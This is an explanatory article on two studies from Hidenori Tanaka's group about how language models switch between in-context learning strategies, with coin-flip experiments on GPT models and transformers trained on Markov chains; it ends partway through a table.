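# How Language Models Switch Between Strategies When Learning From Context: Two Studies From Hidenori Tanaka's Group

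## In-context learning and the question the two studies ask

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a user who types three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, will usually get the fourth translation. Two studies suggest that in-context learning is several strategies rather than a single ability, and that one strategy can replace another as the prompt grows or as training goes on.

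In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT models strings of coin flips and recorded a sharp change from random-looking output to exact repetition. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) on artificial sequences and found that four algorithms account for their predictions. The practical worry, as Bigelow and colleagues point out, is that a model's behavior may shift suddenly in the middle of a conversation if a single extra example can switch it from one strategy to another.

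Hidenori Tanaka, a physicist at NTT Research, the Silicon Valley research arm of the Japanese company NTT, co-wrote both papers. He studied physics at Kyoto University and earned a doctorate in applied physics at Harvard, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Hidenori Tanaka*. The coin-flip paper's first author, Eric Bigelow, worked in Harvard's psychology department, as did Tomer Ullman, who is listed as contributing equally with Tanaka. The other co-authors, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Robert Dick, were then at the University of Michigan, and Lubana also had a post at Harvard's Center for Brain Science. Core Francisco Park and Lubana, both affiliated with Harvard and NTT, share first authorship of the later paper, *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. Itamar Pres of Michigan is listed next, and Tanaka supervised the project, according to the contribution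 statement. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main venues for machine learning, accepted the coin-flip paper for 2024 and the later paper for 2025.

Both papers list Tanaka under NTT's Physics & Informatics Laboratories. In April 2025, NTT Research (2025) turned the team into a separate Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group headed by Tanaka. The team's page, NTT Research's *PAI Lab*, now uses the name "Physics of Artificial Intelligence Laboratories", while a July 2026 press release, NTT Research's *How Do AI Systems Form Beliefs, Organize Knowledge, Learn More Efficiently* (2026), keeps "Group". The release also lists Tanaka as director of the CBS-NTT Program in Physics of Intelligence, a joint program with Harvard.

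### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training repeats this over a very large amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the tokens which really did come next get higher probabilities. Nothing in the procedure refers to tasks or examples. And yet GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, could handle prompts like the following one, which comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*:

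> Albert Einstein was German
> Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
> Marie Curie was

GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". "A physicist" would also have been a good continuation of the line about Curie, but the two lines above make a nationality more likely.

Researchers also use "in-context learning" in a looser sense. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses it for any improvement in prediction as the context grows, and measures it by comparing the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. The coin-flip and Markov-chain studies fit this looser sense better, since a string of flips contains no questions and answers. Below, context length means the number of tokens (coin flips or chain states) that the model has received before it predicts.

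### Averaging over hypotheses, or picking one

One way to describe the Curie prompt is as a problem of inference: what kind of text is this? A list of nationalities is one hypothesis and a set of short biographies is another. Write x for the context, y for what comes next and h for a hypothesis. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability p(h), and it assigns some probability p(x|h), the likelihood, to the context that actually turned up. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior p(h|x), the probability of the hypothesis in light of the context. The prediction is then

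p(y|x) = Σₕ p(y|h) p(h|x)

Model averaging combines the forecasts of all hypotheses, weighting each forecast, p(y|h), by the posterior probability of its hypothesis. Model selection uses only the forecast of the most probable hypothesis, h*, so p(y|x) = p(y|h*), even when other hypotheses are almost as probable.

Bigelow and colleagues illustrate the difference with two hypotheses about a string of 0s and 1s. One is that a fair coin produced it, so each further flip halves the likelihood. The other is that the string alternates (010101 and so on), so the likelihood stays at 1 as long as the pattern holds. The priors are 0.75 for the coin and 0.25 for the pattern. (The paper's appendix prints the same label beside both priors, but the two curves cross only if the coin has the larger one.) For an alternating string, the numbers are as follows.

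| Flips so far | Posterior of the coin | Posterior of the pattern | Chance that the next flip fits the pattern, by averaging | The same, by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1 |

The predicted probability rises with every flip under averaging, but under selection it stays at one half until the second flip, when the pattern becomes more probable than the coin and the prediction jumps to certainty. Raising each posterior to a power τ and rescaling before taking the sum gives a range of cases in between, starting from plain averaging at τ = 1 and approaching selection as τ grows.

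Averaging can also produce a steep curve, so a steep curve alone doesn't prove selection. Suppose the pattern starts with a prior of one in a million instead of one in four. Each flip that fits doubles the pattern's odds against the coin, so under plain averaging its posterior barely changes for the first fifteen flips. Then, between the 17th and the 23rd, it climbs from about 12% to about 89%. On a chart of a hundred flips, this would look like a sudden switch. Telling averaging from selection therefore requires looking at how wide the jump is, and the expected width depends on the hypotheses and priors assumed. Both formulas also describe only a model's output, so a network could match either one without holding anything inside that resembles a list of hypotheses.

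### Markov chains and how to score a prediction

Fair coin flips have no memory. Park and colleagues wanted sequences in which the past matters a little, and took them from Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a fixed set of states, where the chances for the next state depend only on the current one. Its transition matrix lists those chances. With two states, A and B, it might be:

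| | Next state A | Next state B |
|---|---|---|
| Current state A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Current state B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Over a long run, this chain spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B. These shares are its stationary distribution, which means that one more step leaves them unchanged. For A, the share after another step is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3. If π is the row vector of shares and T is the transition matrix, then π = πT.

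A sequence from the chain carries unigram statistics, which are how often each state occurs, and bigram statistics, which are how often each state follows each other state. The bigram statistics are enough to recover the matrix. Shuffling the sequence destroys the bigram statistics but leaves the unigram statistics unchanged.

Suppose a model learns only the unigram statistics of this chain, so it predicts A with probability 2/3 whatever the current state. Park and colleagues measure its error using the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single row of the matrix, with predicted probabilities q and true probabilities p, the divergence is the sum of q log(q/p) over the possible next states. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p generally changes the result, and Park and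 colleagues put the model's predictions first. They then average over the rows, weighting each by its state's probability in the true chain's stationary distribution. In the example, the divergence is 0.049 for row A and 0.145 for row B (with natural logarithms), so the weighted average is about 0.08. The model does worse after a B, where it gives A much too high a probability.

The training data in the study come from a fixed number of chains, N, which is also its measure of data diversity. An in-distribution test uses a sequence from one of those N chains, and an out-of-distribution test uses a sequence from a newly drawn chain. The new chains are generated by the same random procedure as the training chains, so they are out-of-distribution only in the sense that their transition matrices are new. A model that works out the transitions from the context alone should do about equally well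 on both tests. A model that matches the context to chains it has memorized should do well on the in-distribution test but badly on the out-of-distribution one, because it hasn't memorized the new chain's matrix.

### Four earlier findings

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with first proposing the Bayesian account of in-context learning. In their account, a training document usually keeps to one theme or format, which they call a latent concept. For example, a short biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the first sentences, and it can then use the same inference on a prompt. This is difficult because prompts string together separate examples in a way that training documents usually don't. A prompt might go from Einstein's nationality, "German", straight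 to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography of Einstein would not do.

Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed. The proof assumes training data from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are Markov chains whose states can be observed only through the tokens they emit. It also requires the prompt's concept to differ from the other concepts by more than the odd format obscures. The weight of each other concept then contains a factor exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is an average log-likelihood ratio that converges to a negative value. That weight therefore shrinks exponentially as examples are added, so averaging over concepts in effect selects the prompt's concept. The theory also fit their experiments on a small artificial dataset, where transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. But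 Bigelow and colleagues observe that the learning curves in this and similar work decline smoothly, without the plateaus and sudden drops they found in GPT models.

A theory of this sort doesn't explain what the network physically does. Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed a mechanism called the induction head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An induction head works with another head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position a record of the token just before it. The induction head uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the token that followed it more probable. If B followed A earlier in the text, the pair predicts B after the next A, whatever tokens A and B are. The mechanism therefore works for sequences that were never in the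 training data, and it depends on the same information as bigram statistics.

Induction heads form suddenly, early in training, at the same time as in-context learning sharply improves. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement moved to that time too. When they disabled the heads in small models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. They call their evidence strong and causal for small models built only from attention layers. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and they called it a hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning there.

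Two papers from 2023 examined how training affects in-context learning. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression problems and varied how many different problems the training data contained. Park and colleagues report that they found a threshold. A model trained on few problems behaved like a Bayesian who averages over those problems and allows for no others, while a model trained on enough of them could solve new ones from the context. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues found that models can also lose the ability. With further training, a model that had come to rely on its context drifted toward answers stored in its weights. Researchers call this loss transience.

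### One prompt growing, many models training

These results came from separate set-ups that used regression, classification or ordinary text, and Park and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to know which results are general. They therefore looked for one task that was simple enough to analyze but would show all the known effects. They trained two-layer transformers from scratch, varying the context length, the number of training steps and N, and tested which algorithm best accounted for the predictions in each combination. Because they generated the data, they knew the true transition matrix in every test and could compute exactly what each candidate algorithm would predict.

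Bigelow and colleagues had no such control because their main subjects were finished commercial models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data and weights OpenAI did not release. They repeated some of the tests on open models. They could vary the prompt and record the generated text and, for some models, the probabilities of the next tokens. They compare this to how psychologists study human learning through behavior. The method let them follow one model through a single context as it grew one flip at a time, and compare the shape of the resulting curve with what averaging and selection would each produce.

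## How GPT models switch from random flips to repetition within one prompt

Asking a model for random coin flips is useful for studying how it produces its output. The request has no correct answer, so the model can follow any procedure that yields heads and tails, and the sequence shows traces of the one it used. Each flip also has only two options, so a researcher can list all 64 ways a sequence might continue over the next six flips and look up the probability of each.

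Bigelow and colleagues call their approach "cognitive interpretability". It falls between benchmarks, which score answers as right or wrong, and mechanistic interpretability, which traces computations inside the network. They propose simple algorithms that might produce the model's output and check how well each one fits. They mainly studied text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that was no longer publicly accessible by January 2024, so outsiders can't rerun the central experiments.

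### What makes a sequence look random

A fair coin produces TTHTHHTH and HTTTTTTT with the same probability, 1 in 256, but most people say the first looks more random. One explanation is that the second has a short description: one head, then seven tails. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. If |x| is the number of flips, a fair coin gives the sequence a probability of 2^−|x|. For the non-random alternative, the definition keeps only the shortest program and gives it a weight of 2^−K(x), so each extra bit of program halves the weight. The randomness of x is the logarithm (to base 2) of the first number divided by the second:

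randomness(x) = K(x) − |x|

When a pattern repeats, |x| grows but K(x) hardly changes, so the score falls by about one with every flip. In a sequence without a pattern, K(x) grows about as fast as |x|. K(x) can't be much larger than |x|, because a program can always just print the sequence, so the score never rises much above zero. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every sequence, so the experiments used a few simple models, such as biased coins, Markov chains and repeating patterns.

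### Flips that are too even

In the generation task, the prompt asked for 1,000 flips of a weighted coin and stated the probabilities of heads and tails. Bigelow and colleagues supplied the first flip, "Heads", to set the format. They collected 200 sequences from each model for each of 13 probabilities of tails, from 5% to 95%, and kept 50 flips of each sequence.

The share of tails from text-davinci-003 roughly followed the stated chance, but it varied less from one sequence to the next than it would with a real coin, and long runs of one side were too rare. People make the same mistake, known as the gambler's fallacy, when they invent random sequences. GPT-4 followed the stated chance more closely and had a weaker bias against runs. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) showed no clear bias of this kind, and when tails was the likelier side, most of its sequences ended up repeating tails. When asked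 for exactly 50% tails, the newer models mostly alternated between heads and tails, but they didn't when asked for 49% or 51%.

To describe this behavior, Bigelow and colleagues used a "window average" model with a memory of five flips. If p is the intended chance of tails, then

probability that the next flip is tails = 2p − (share of tails in the last five flips)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For p = 0.5 and four tails in the last five flips, the next tail has a probability of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. After five tails in a row the probability is zero, so no run can be longer than five.

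This model fit the GPT-3.5 sequences better than an ideal coin. But a memory of five flips can't explain why text-davinci-003 kept repeating particular stretches of ten or twenty flips, and the mismatch grew with the length of the stretch. Some of the repeats might be copied from the training data. Bigelow and colleagues doubt that copying explains all of them, since thousands of different stretches appeared and most were rare, but they say ruling it out would take more experiments.

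They also suggest that fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may bias models against repetition in general. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) later supported this by comparing random number sequences from models before and after such training. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models, as in truly random samples, and zero for all the fine-tuned ones. Newer models still have trouble choosing randomly. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), language models played matching pennies, a game that rewards unpredictable choices. Models that could see their own past choices alternated, filled quotas or stuck with one option instead of choosing independently each time.

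### From random flips to a repeated pattern

For the switching experiment, the prompt said that the samples might come from a fair coin or from some non-random algorithm. It then gave the start of a sequence that repeated a short pattern, such as 011 (heads, tails, tails). Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of flips and added up the probability of every continuation that fit the pattern. For 011 there are three such continuations among the 64 possible ones, because the count allows the pattern to start at any point:

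p(y ∈ (011)ⁿ | x) = p(011011 | x) + p(110110 | x) + p(101101 | x)

A fair coin would score 3/64, or about 5%. With little context, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also scored low. As the context grew, its score rose sharply to close to 1, which means it had switched to repeating the pattern. The curves for text-davinci-003 were smoother for the longer patterns and did not reach 1.

Some of the steepness could come from the measure. A model that gets each flip right with a probability of 0.8 has a 26% chance of getting six in a row right, but at 0.98 the chance is 89%. Steady improvement on single flips can therefore look like a sudden late improvement on six in a row. Bigelow and colleagues also tried shorter continuations and found that the curves were less stable below four flips. However, the curves moved closer together as the continuations got longer. If the model were still losing a fixed share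 of probability at every flip, the curves would have kept dropping.

The judgment task avoids this problem because the answer is a single word. The researchers showed the model a sequence, asked whether it came from "a random process with no pattern" or a non-random algorithm, and recorded the probabilities of "Random" and "Non". They tested nine repeating patterns in sequences of up to 100 flips. For each pattern, text-davinci-003 first gave "Random" a high probability, then shifted over a short stretch of flips to giving "Non" a high probability. The length at which it switched depended on the pattern.

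### Controls and exceptions

To check whether the model simply answers "Non" to any long sequence, Bigelow and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 twenty sequences of truly random flips. The average probability of "Random" was higher for short sequences and settled at around 0.6 for longer ones, whereas for repeating patterns it dropped almost to zero. A level of only 0.6 is not very surprising, because by the definition above, a patternless sequence never builds up much evidence for randomness, however long it gets.

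A long repetition might also make the model stop following its instructions and copy whatever came last. This is a serious worry because GPT-3.5 learned the patterns even when the prompt described only a fair coin. Bigelow and colleagues therefore took ten multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, and put alternating heads and tails where the answer should have gone. On most questions, text-davinci-003 kept a high probability of returning to the answer, even after hundreds of tokens of flips. On a few, it became more likely to continue the flips, but with one exception the answer letters still had a probability of 5–20%. That probability applies at every second flip, so even at 5% the model would have about a 92% chance of returning to the question within a hundred flips. This rules out blind copying, but a copying mechanism such as an induction head could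 still have been at work in the original task, where the prompt had asked for more flips.

Sharp switches in the judgments of text-davinci-003 also became less common as patterns grew longer, though many patterns of 8, 10 and 12 flips still produced them. Bigelow and colleagues point out that longer patterns are harder to represent and probably rarer in the training data.

The two models with the clearest switches showed them on different tasks. In generation, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had the cleaner curves, but in judgment it had no stable period of favoring "Random" and switched sharply for only some patterns. Most older models showed no switch. The smallest OpenAI model available, text-ada-001, did produce S-shaped curves, but they peaked near 0.5 and turned at about 50 flips for every pattern. This shared turning point suggests that the model was responding to the length of the sequence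 rather than the evidence in it.

The study also covered thirteen open models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Tulu 2 families. Those with more than 50 billion parameters generated random-looking flips much like those of the GPT models. In the judgment task, only tulu-2-dpo-70b switched sharply. It was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu model without DPO had a fairly flat curve. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that a sharp switch may need both a large model and training on preferences or rewards, but one open model is weak evidence for this. Preference training might also just push probabilities toward 0 and 1, which would make any gradual change look more abrupt.

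### Does a sharp switch mean model selection?

Bigelow and colleagues argue that the S-shaped curves support model selection over model averaging. In their example of the coin and the alternating pattern, only selection produces a jump.

But averaging also looks abrupt when the pattern starts with a very low prior, and the paper's definition of randomness implies such priors. If the shortest program for a pattern takes 20 bits, the odds of the pattern against the coin start at 2^−20 and reach 2^(n−20) after n flips that fit the pattern. The table shows the resulting belief in the pattern under plain averaging and under soft selection, the paper's name for the compromise with a power τ.

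| Flips | Belief in the pattern, plain averaging | Soft selection with τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 15 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 18 | 20% | 6% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 22 | 80% | 94% |
| 25 | 97% | 99.9% |

Plain averaging takes the belief from 3% to 97% in ten flips. Changing the prior would make the switch happen earlier or later, but not more gradually. In the judgment task, the answer names the hypothesis, so a model that gave "Random" the posterior probability of randomness would trace an S-shaped curve without selecting a hypothesis.

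The formula for soft selection is

p_τ(y|x) = Σₕ p(y|h) · p(h|x)^τ / Σₕ′ p(h′|x)^τ

With two hypotheses, this multiplies the logarithm of the odds by τ. For τ = 2, the odds in the example become 2^(2(n−20)), and the climb from 3% to 97% takes five flips instead of ten. But averaging would give the same curve if each flip carried two bits of evidence and the prior odds were 2^−40. Estimating τ from the steepness of a curve therefore requires knowing how much evidence each flip carries.

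When the alternative is a fair coin, one flip gives at most one bit of evidence for a pattern. But GPT-3.5 doesn't treat random flips as fair. Suppose its "random" hypothesis is the window-average model with p = 0.5, and the pattern is 0111. Once the pattern is under way, the window model gives the next four correct flips probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Their product is 0.0128, compared with 0.0625 for a fair coin. The evidence for the pattern is then almost 1.6 bits per flip, and plain averaging produces the same rise in about six flips. The window model's bias against runs makes the switch sharper because the repeated pattern contains runs of 1s.

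A trained network can also average over possible rules and still change its predictions almost at once. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained small transformers to infer a rule from pairs of numbers between 0 and 15. The rule either added a fixed amount, wrapping around after 15, or matched the numbers arbitrarily one to one. For an ideal Bayesian who averages over both kinds of rule, they are equally likely after one pair. If the second pair shows the same shift, the probability of the shift rule rises to 94%, because an arbitrary matching would produce that shift only one time in fifteen. A third pair with the same shift raises it to 99.5%. The entropy of the transformer's predictions (a measure of their uncertainty) came within about 0.12 bits of the ideal on average, and within 0.01 bits on a related task. "Model selection" in the title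 means calculating the probability of each kind of rule rather than keeping only the best one.

### Belief updating in newer models

Several of the same researchers later fit an explicit equation to such curves. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled prompts with up to 128 answered questions. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the answers all fit one persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The researchers then measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit the persona too. They also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. Their equation for the log odds of the persona, after N examples and with steering of strength m, is

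log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior odds, a is the effect of steering and γ is the weight of the evidence. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before when α is between 0 and 1. A sigmoid function turns the log odds into a probability, which starts low, climbs quickly and levels off. The model switches when the log odds reach zero, at N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)), so steering toward the persona reduces the number of examples needed.

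The predictions closely matched the models' actual behavior on held-out data. The average correlation across five personas was r = 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The held-out data used new steering strengths but the same context lengths as the fit, so this tests predictions about steering more than predictions about longer prompts.

In this equation, the probability of an answer equals the belief in the persona, as averaging predicts when each hypothesis fully determines the answer. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) likewise models behavior as a posterior-weighted average of strategies. Hard selection would produce a step. But soft selection fits the equation equally well, because τ would only multiply a, b and γ, and the researchers estimate all three from the data. They also fit the curve to averages over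 100 different prompts. These averages would be smooth even if the model switched instantly at a different point for each prompt. The coin-flip paper had already warned that averages over many samples can hide sudden changes.

### Biased coins

Coins with an unknown bias provide a different test because the model must update an estimate gradually rather than choose between two explanations. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that all the open models they tested favored heads before seeing any flips. They then showed the models 50 flips with a 75% chance of heads, followed by 50 with a 25% chance. The predictions roughly followed Bayes' rule with older flips given less weight. The best-fitting discount factor was 0.88 per flip for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. At those rates, a flip five steps back counts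 about half as much as the latest one in the first model, and about 2% as much in the second. Gemma's instruction-tuned version also discounted older flips more heavily than its base model did, but Mistral's discounted them less.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models up to 100 flips, one at a time, and asked each to predict the next. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often moved too far toward 0 or 1. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian who initially considered every bias equally likely would give the next head a probability of 76/102, or about 75%. Selecting the single most probable bias would also give 75%. A prediction near 100% must therefore come from something else, perhaps from favoring the more likely outcome, which the instruction to predict the next flip may well encourage. With a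 repeating pattern, favoring the more likely outcome and favoring the more likely hypothesis lead to the same flip, so either could explain the sharp rise in GPT-3.5's generated repetitions.

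## Four algorithms in transformers trained on Markov chains

Unlike Bigelow and colleagues, Park and colleagues made their own training data. For each model, they first generated a fixed set of N Markov chains, with N ranging from 4 to 2,048 in powers of two. Each chain has ten states. They drew each row of its transition matrix from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, in which every list of ten probabilities that add up to one is equally likely.

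To make a training sequence, a program picks one of the N chains at random, draws a first state from its stationary distribution and runs the chain until the sequence has 512 states. A two-layer transformer learns to predict each state from the ones before it, training on 128 sequences per step for about 108,000 steps. Every step uses new sequences, so the model has practically no chance to memorize a sequence, but it can memorize the chains' transition matrices. For N = 2,048, that would mean storing 20,480 rows of ten probabilities each.

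### The four algorithms

A model can summarize its context with unigram or bigram statistics. It can then use the summary for retrieval or inference. In retrieval, the model works out which training chains fit the context and predicts from those memorized chains. In inference, it predicts from the statistics of the context alone. Combining these options gives four algorithms: Uni-Ret, Bi-Ret, Uni-Inf and Bi-Inf.

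The inference algorithms only count. Let t be the number of states in the context, i the current (last) state and k the number of possible states. The probability that the next state is j is then

Uni-Inf: (occurrences of j) / t

Bi-Inf: (1 + transitions from i to j) / (k + transitions out of i)

The extra 1 and k follow from Bayes' rule if every possible row of probabilities is equally likely at the start. They prevent a transition that hasn't occurred yet from getting a probability of zero, and they matter less as the counts grow.

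The retrieval algorithms average over the training chains. Each chain n has a prior pₙ (how often the program picks it), a stationary distribution πₙ and a transition matrix Tₙ. If Lₙ is the likelihood of the context x₁, …, xₜ under chain n, then

probability of j ∝ Σₙ pₙ · Lₙ · Tₙ(i, j)

Uni-Ret: Lₙ = πₙ(x₁) · πₙ(x₂) · … · πₙ(xₜ)

Bi-Ret: Lₙ = Tₙ(x₁, x₂) · Tₙ(x₂, x₃) · … · Tₙ(xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

This is model averaging with the training chains as the hypotheses. Uni-Ret ignores the order of the states when it weights the chains, but its prediction still depends on the current state because it uses the chains' transition matrices. Park and colleagues also defined two retrieval algorithms that predict from the chains' stationary distributions instead, but these added little to the explanation of the models' behavior.

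### An example in which all four disagree

The following example is not from the paper. It has two states, A and B, and two equally likely training chains.

| | A→A | B→A | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Chain 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The context AAABAAAB has six As and two Bs. Its seven transitions are four A→A, two A→B and one B→A. The current state is B. The four algorithms give the following probabilities that A comes next.

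- **Uni-Inf:** 6/8 = 0.75.
- **Bi-Inf:** (1 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.67. The context contains only one transition out of B, and it goes to A.
- **Uni-Ret:** The likelihoods are 0.75⁶ × 0.25² for chain 1 and 0.25⁶ × 0.75² for chain 2, a ratio of 81 to 1. Chain 1 therefore has a weight of 81/82, or 0.988, and the prediction is 0.988 × 0.3 + 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.30.
- **Bi-Ret:** The likelihoods are 0.9⁴ × 0.1² × 0.3 = 0.00197 for chain 1 and 0.7⁴ × 0.3² × 0.1 = 0.00216 for chain 2. The weights are 0.477 and 0.523, and the prediction is 0.477 × 0.3 + 0.523 × 0.1 = 0.20.

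The retrieval algorithms can't predict a probability above 0.3 for moving from B to A, because neither training chain makes that move more often than that. They disagree because the many As suggest chain 1, while two A→B steps out of six are more typical of chain 2.

### Two tests and a map

To find out whether a model uses unigram or bigram statistics, Park and colleagues shuffled the context and measured how much the model's error grew. Shuffling destroys only the bigram statistics, so it shouldn't affect Uni-Inf or Uni-Ret. In the example, reordering the context to AAAAAABB lowers the Bi-Inf prediction from 0.67 to 0.33, and BAAAAAAB raises the Bi-Ret prediction from 0.20 to 0.26. To get a score, they divided the growth in error by the error of a predictor that knows only the stationary distribution, and limited the result to between 0 and 1.

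The other test separates retrieval from inference. Park and colleagues gave the model a sequence from a new chain and put together a full transition matrix from its predictions. They then compared this matrix with the training chains and with an equally large set of freshly drawn chains that the model had never seen. The score is

1 − (KL divergence from the nearest training chain) / (KL divergence from the nearest fresh chain)

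A model that relies only on the context should be about equally close to both sets, so its score should be around 0. A model that reproduces a training matrix exactly scores 1.

Park and colleagues ran both tests across training steps and values of N. The results divide the map into four regions, which they call algorithmic phases. An algorithmic phase is a continuous range of settings in which one algorithm accounts for the model's predictions. As a check, they computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of each algorithm, and it was low in the expected regions. The order of the phases depends on N:

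| N | Main algorithm as training goes on |
|---|---|
| 4 | Uni-Inf, then Uni-Ret, then Bi-Ret |
| 64 | Uni-Inf, then Bi-Inf, then Bi-Ret |
| 2,048 | Uni-Inf, then Bi-Inf |

The effect of N is clearest after 839 training steps. The in-distribution error rises slightly with N, since there are more chains to learn. The out-of-distribution error falls slowly at first, then drops abruptly at N = 64. Above that, the two errors are almost the same. This threshold is specific to this model and stage of training. A transformer with learned position embeddings (a different way of encoding token positions) needed 256 chains before Bi-Inf appeared. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, also found a threshold in training set size, above which transformers estimated transitions from the context instead of memorizing training patterns.

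Park and colleagues also tested the model on the states 0, 1, 2 repeated over and over, a context that their Dirichlet distribution is very unlikely to produce. In the Uni-Inf phase, the model couldn't follow the pattern because its predicted probabilities didn't depend on the last state. In the Bi-Inf phase, it continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. Further training brought it into the Bi-Ret phase, where it generated a sequence from the training chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy dropped to one third.

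### What a longer context changes

Retrieval needs less context than inference when the sequence comes from a training chain. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) calculated how well ideal versions of the four algorithms perform with 128 training chains. Bi-Ret came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while Uni-Ret needed about 1,000. Bi-Inf caught up with Bi-Ret only after about 10,000 states, because it has to estimate all ten rows of the transition matrix from the sequence instead of identifying one chain out of 128.

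On a new chain, more context can make retrieval worse. With a short context, many training chains are still plausible, so retrieval averages over them. A longer context narrows them down to the single chain that fits best, which is still the wrong one. With two states, this closest match is usually better than the average, because the chains only have to match on two numbers. With ten states, they have to match on ten whole rows of transition probabilities, so even the closest chain can be worse than the average.

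Park and colleagues measured both distances for chains with different numbers of states. As the number of states grew, the distance from a new chain to its nearest neighbor in the training set increased much faster than the distance to the mean of all chains. Eventually the mean became the better prediction, and the size of the training set had only a mild effect. For a single row of ten probabilities, using an unrelated row from the same distribution gives an expected KL divergence of 0.9, while giving all ten states the same probability gives only 0.53. The nearest training chain is better than an unrelated one, but to beat the mean it has to make up this difference across the whole matrix.

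This may explain early ascent, in which a model's error first rises and then falls as the prompt gets more examples. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, proposed that a few examples can lead a model to retrieve the wrong skill, and that the error falls once there are enough examples to learn the task directly. They derived this from a model of training data in which tasks come in groups. In their analysis, the first examples mostly change how probable each group is, and later ones increasingly change the estimate of the task.

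Park and colleagues reproduced early ascent with N = 32 and long training. At short context lengths, the transformer used mostly Bi-Ret and matched the context to a wrong chain. At longer lengths, it moved toward Uni-Inf, and the error came back down. The error can fall only so far, because Uni-Inf ignores the current state and can't do better than predicting the stationary distribution.

Prompts often work even when their examples have wrong labels. For example, a model may still classify movie reviews correctly after seeing reviews with random "positive" and "negative" labels, because the examples are enough for it to recognize the task. Lin and Lee also predicted that if this is retrieval, adding more of these examples should eventually do harm, as the model starts learning the wrong labels. They call this effect bounded efficacy, and found it in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4.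 They suggest that earlier studies missed it by using too few examples.

The Markov-chain version shuffles the context instead of using wrong labels. With few states, the transformer mostly uses Uni-Ret, which can still find roughly the right chain because shuffling preserves the unigram statistics. With more states, it mostly uses Bi-Inf, which learns the scrambled transitions, so the error stops falling and then rises slightly. The analogy isn't exact because shuffling completely destroys the relationship between neighboring states, while random labels leave the reviews intact.

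### Evidence from neurons and attention

Besides analyzing the models' output, Park and colleagues looked for the memorized matrices inside the network. Each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every position separately after the attention step. For each neuron in the last MLP, they computed the next-state probabilities that the neuron would produce on its own. They then rebuilt the transition matrices by choosing, for each row, the neuron whose probabilities were closest to that row. The table shows the average KL divergence between the rebuilt and the true rows.

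| Model | Chains from training | New chains |
|---|---|---|
| N = 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
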